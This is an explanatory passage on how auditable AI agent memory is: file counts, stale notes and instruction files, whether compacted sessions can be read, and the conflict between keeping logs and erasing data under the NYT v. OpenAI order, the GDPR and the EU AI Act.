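A small number of memory files is easy to audit. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) examines what agents choose to write down. In one experiment, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept about ten and did much better. (Lorica gives the newer model's count as ten, while the headline of 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, gives it as nine.) The newer model had saved plans and rules it had tested, rather than information it could see anyway.

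The two models differed in much more than the number of files they kept, so the experiment doesn't show that 413 files made the older one worse. But the number still matters for auditing. If each file had 200 words, an auditor reading 250 words a minute would need eight minutes to read ten files and five and a half hours to read 413. It would be possible to read them all, but most people would search them instead, and might miss something by searching for the wrong word.

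Memory is useful enough that operators are unlikely to give it up to make auditing easier. In another of the report's experiments, agents answered a series of questions about a database, each in a new session, and received the correct answer afterwards. Only their notes carried over between sessions. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, gives Claude Opus 5.5's average score as 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved by about the same amount.

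But according to the same summary, unverified guesses and old records in the notes also interfered with later work. In one case Lorica describes, a note with a wrong location kept sending an agent the wrong way until an offline review found the mistake. The report separates an agent's notes from the transcripts of what it did and saw. The transcripts make such a correction possible because a reviewer can compare the note with the original observation. If a company deletes transcripts early to protect privacy, reviewers can no longer make that comparison.

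How the notes are written affects how easily someone can check them. Lorica also recounts a contract analysis task in which several agents updated one shared table at the same time and kept only 41 of the 57 facts they needed. When the developers rebuilt the memory with one page per contract and quoted the terms word for word, it captured all 57. The property company would similarly keep one page per lease, with the end date in the lease's own words. An auditor can compare a quotation with its source in seconds but has to interpret a paraphrase first. The letter about "the premises" could also be filed on the Hull lease's page, if somebody recognised what it referred to.

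An agent with outdated memories can perform worse than one with no memory. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31, so deleting the whole store would have improved the first agent's answers.

Coding agents read instruction files at the start of every session. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Assunção, 2026) tested whether agents correct these files after finding them to be wrong. The study used three outdated instructions from real projects: a test command, the location of some code and a procedure for adding a component. Two models worked on 22 maintenance tasks with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs.

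The agents followed the outdated instructions when these were relevant to the task, sometimes even when the correct information was elsewhere in the project. They generally recovered from the resulting failures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about a third more tool calls, or roughly two more per run, when the test command was out of date. In the other cases, Assunção could not detect any extra work. None of the agents corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same outdated instructions.

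Correcting the instruction stopped the agents from using the obsolete paths, and removing it stopped most attempts to use them. A person who edits a memory file can therefore expect the edit to work, at least where the model has no competing source. Knowing that the file needs an edit is harder, because the agents usually finished their tasks and an operator who looked only at the results would have seen nothing wrong.

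### Whether customers can read a compacted session

Compaction adds one more record, and providers differ on whether the customer can read it.

A developer can't search OpenAI's encrypted compaction item for the Hull date or remove one sentence from it. Anthropic's compaction feature, which AAIF lists as in beta for certain Claude models, produces a plain-text summary like the one in He's tutorial. Google's open-source Agent Development Kit has a language model summarise older events and stores the summary in the session, where the developer can read it. Google's interface for live spoken conversation can instead drop the oldest turns once the window fills, which leaves no summary to inspect.

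The readable summaries let an auditor compare what the agent read with what it kept. If the original session contained the letter extending the lease and the summary gives 2027, the auditor can tell that the correct date was lost during summarization. If an item is encrypted, the auditor can only question the model before and after compaction and compare the answers.

OpenAI customers can avoid the problem by asking the model for a plain-text summary and starting a new session from it, instead of using the encrypted item. This is less convenient, and the agent may not continue its work as well. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, offers another partial remedy. It can prompt the model to save important information in memory files before it compacts a session, according to AAIF. Auditors can read these files, but they contain what the model selected as important, which may not include a detail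 that later matters. Anyone erasing data also has to delete it from these files.

### When the log has to stay

Every audit method in the preceding sections requires somebody to keep records, and a record kept for an audit is also a copy that was not deleted. A 2025 court case showed how this conflict affects ChatGPT users.

The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and it and other publishers argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and to API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

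OpenAI objected and lost. In October the judge approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve chats deleted after 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the Times had identified.

For about four and a half months, a user could delete a chat from view but had no way of removing it from OpenAI's systems. ChatGPT no longer used the deleted chat, so a test that questioned the assistant about it would have found no trace, even though OpenAI still stored it. The customers not covered by the order were mostly those whose contracts already kept their data out of OpenAI's ordinary logs or under separate terms, and a private individual could not easily get such a contract.

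EU law imposes duties to erase data and duties to keep it, and these can conflict. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The organisation may refuse where it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and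 credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

An assistant that looks up lease dates would not normally count as high-risk, but one that the property company used to rank job applicants would. The logging duty covers events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't require a permanent copy of every prompt, so the company has some choice about what to keep. It could store the full text of each session for a limited period, and afterwards keep only the time, the document numbers and a hash of each document (a short code computed from the text). If a copy of the letter about the Hull warehouse turned up later, the company could use the hash to check whether it was the version the assistant had read. But the letter can't be recovered from the hash, so once the full text was deleted, nobody could replay the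 session or test whether the letter had changed the answer.
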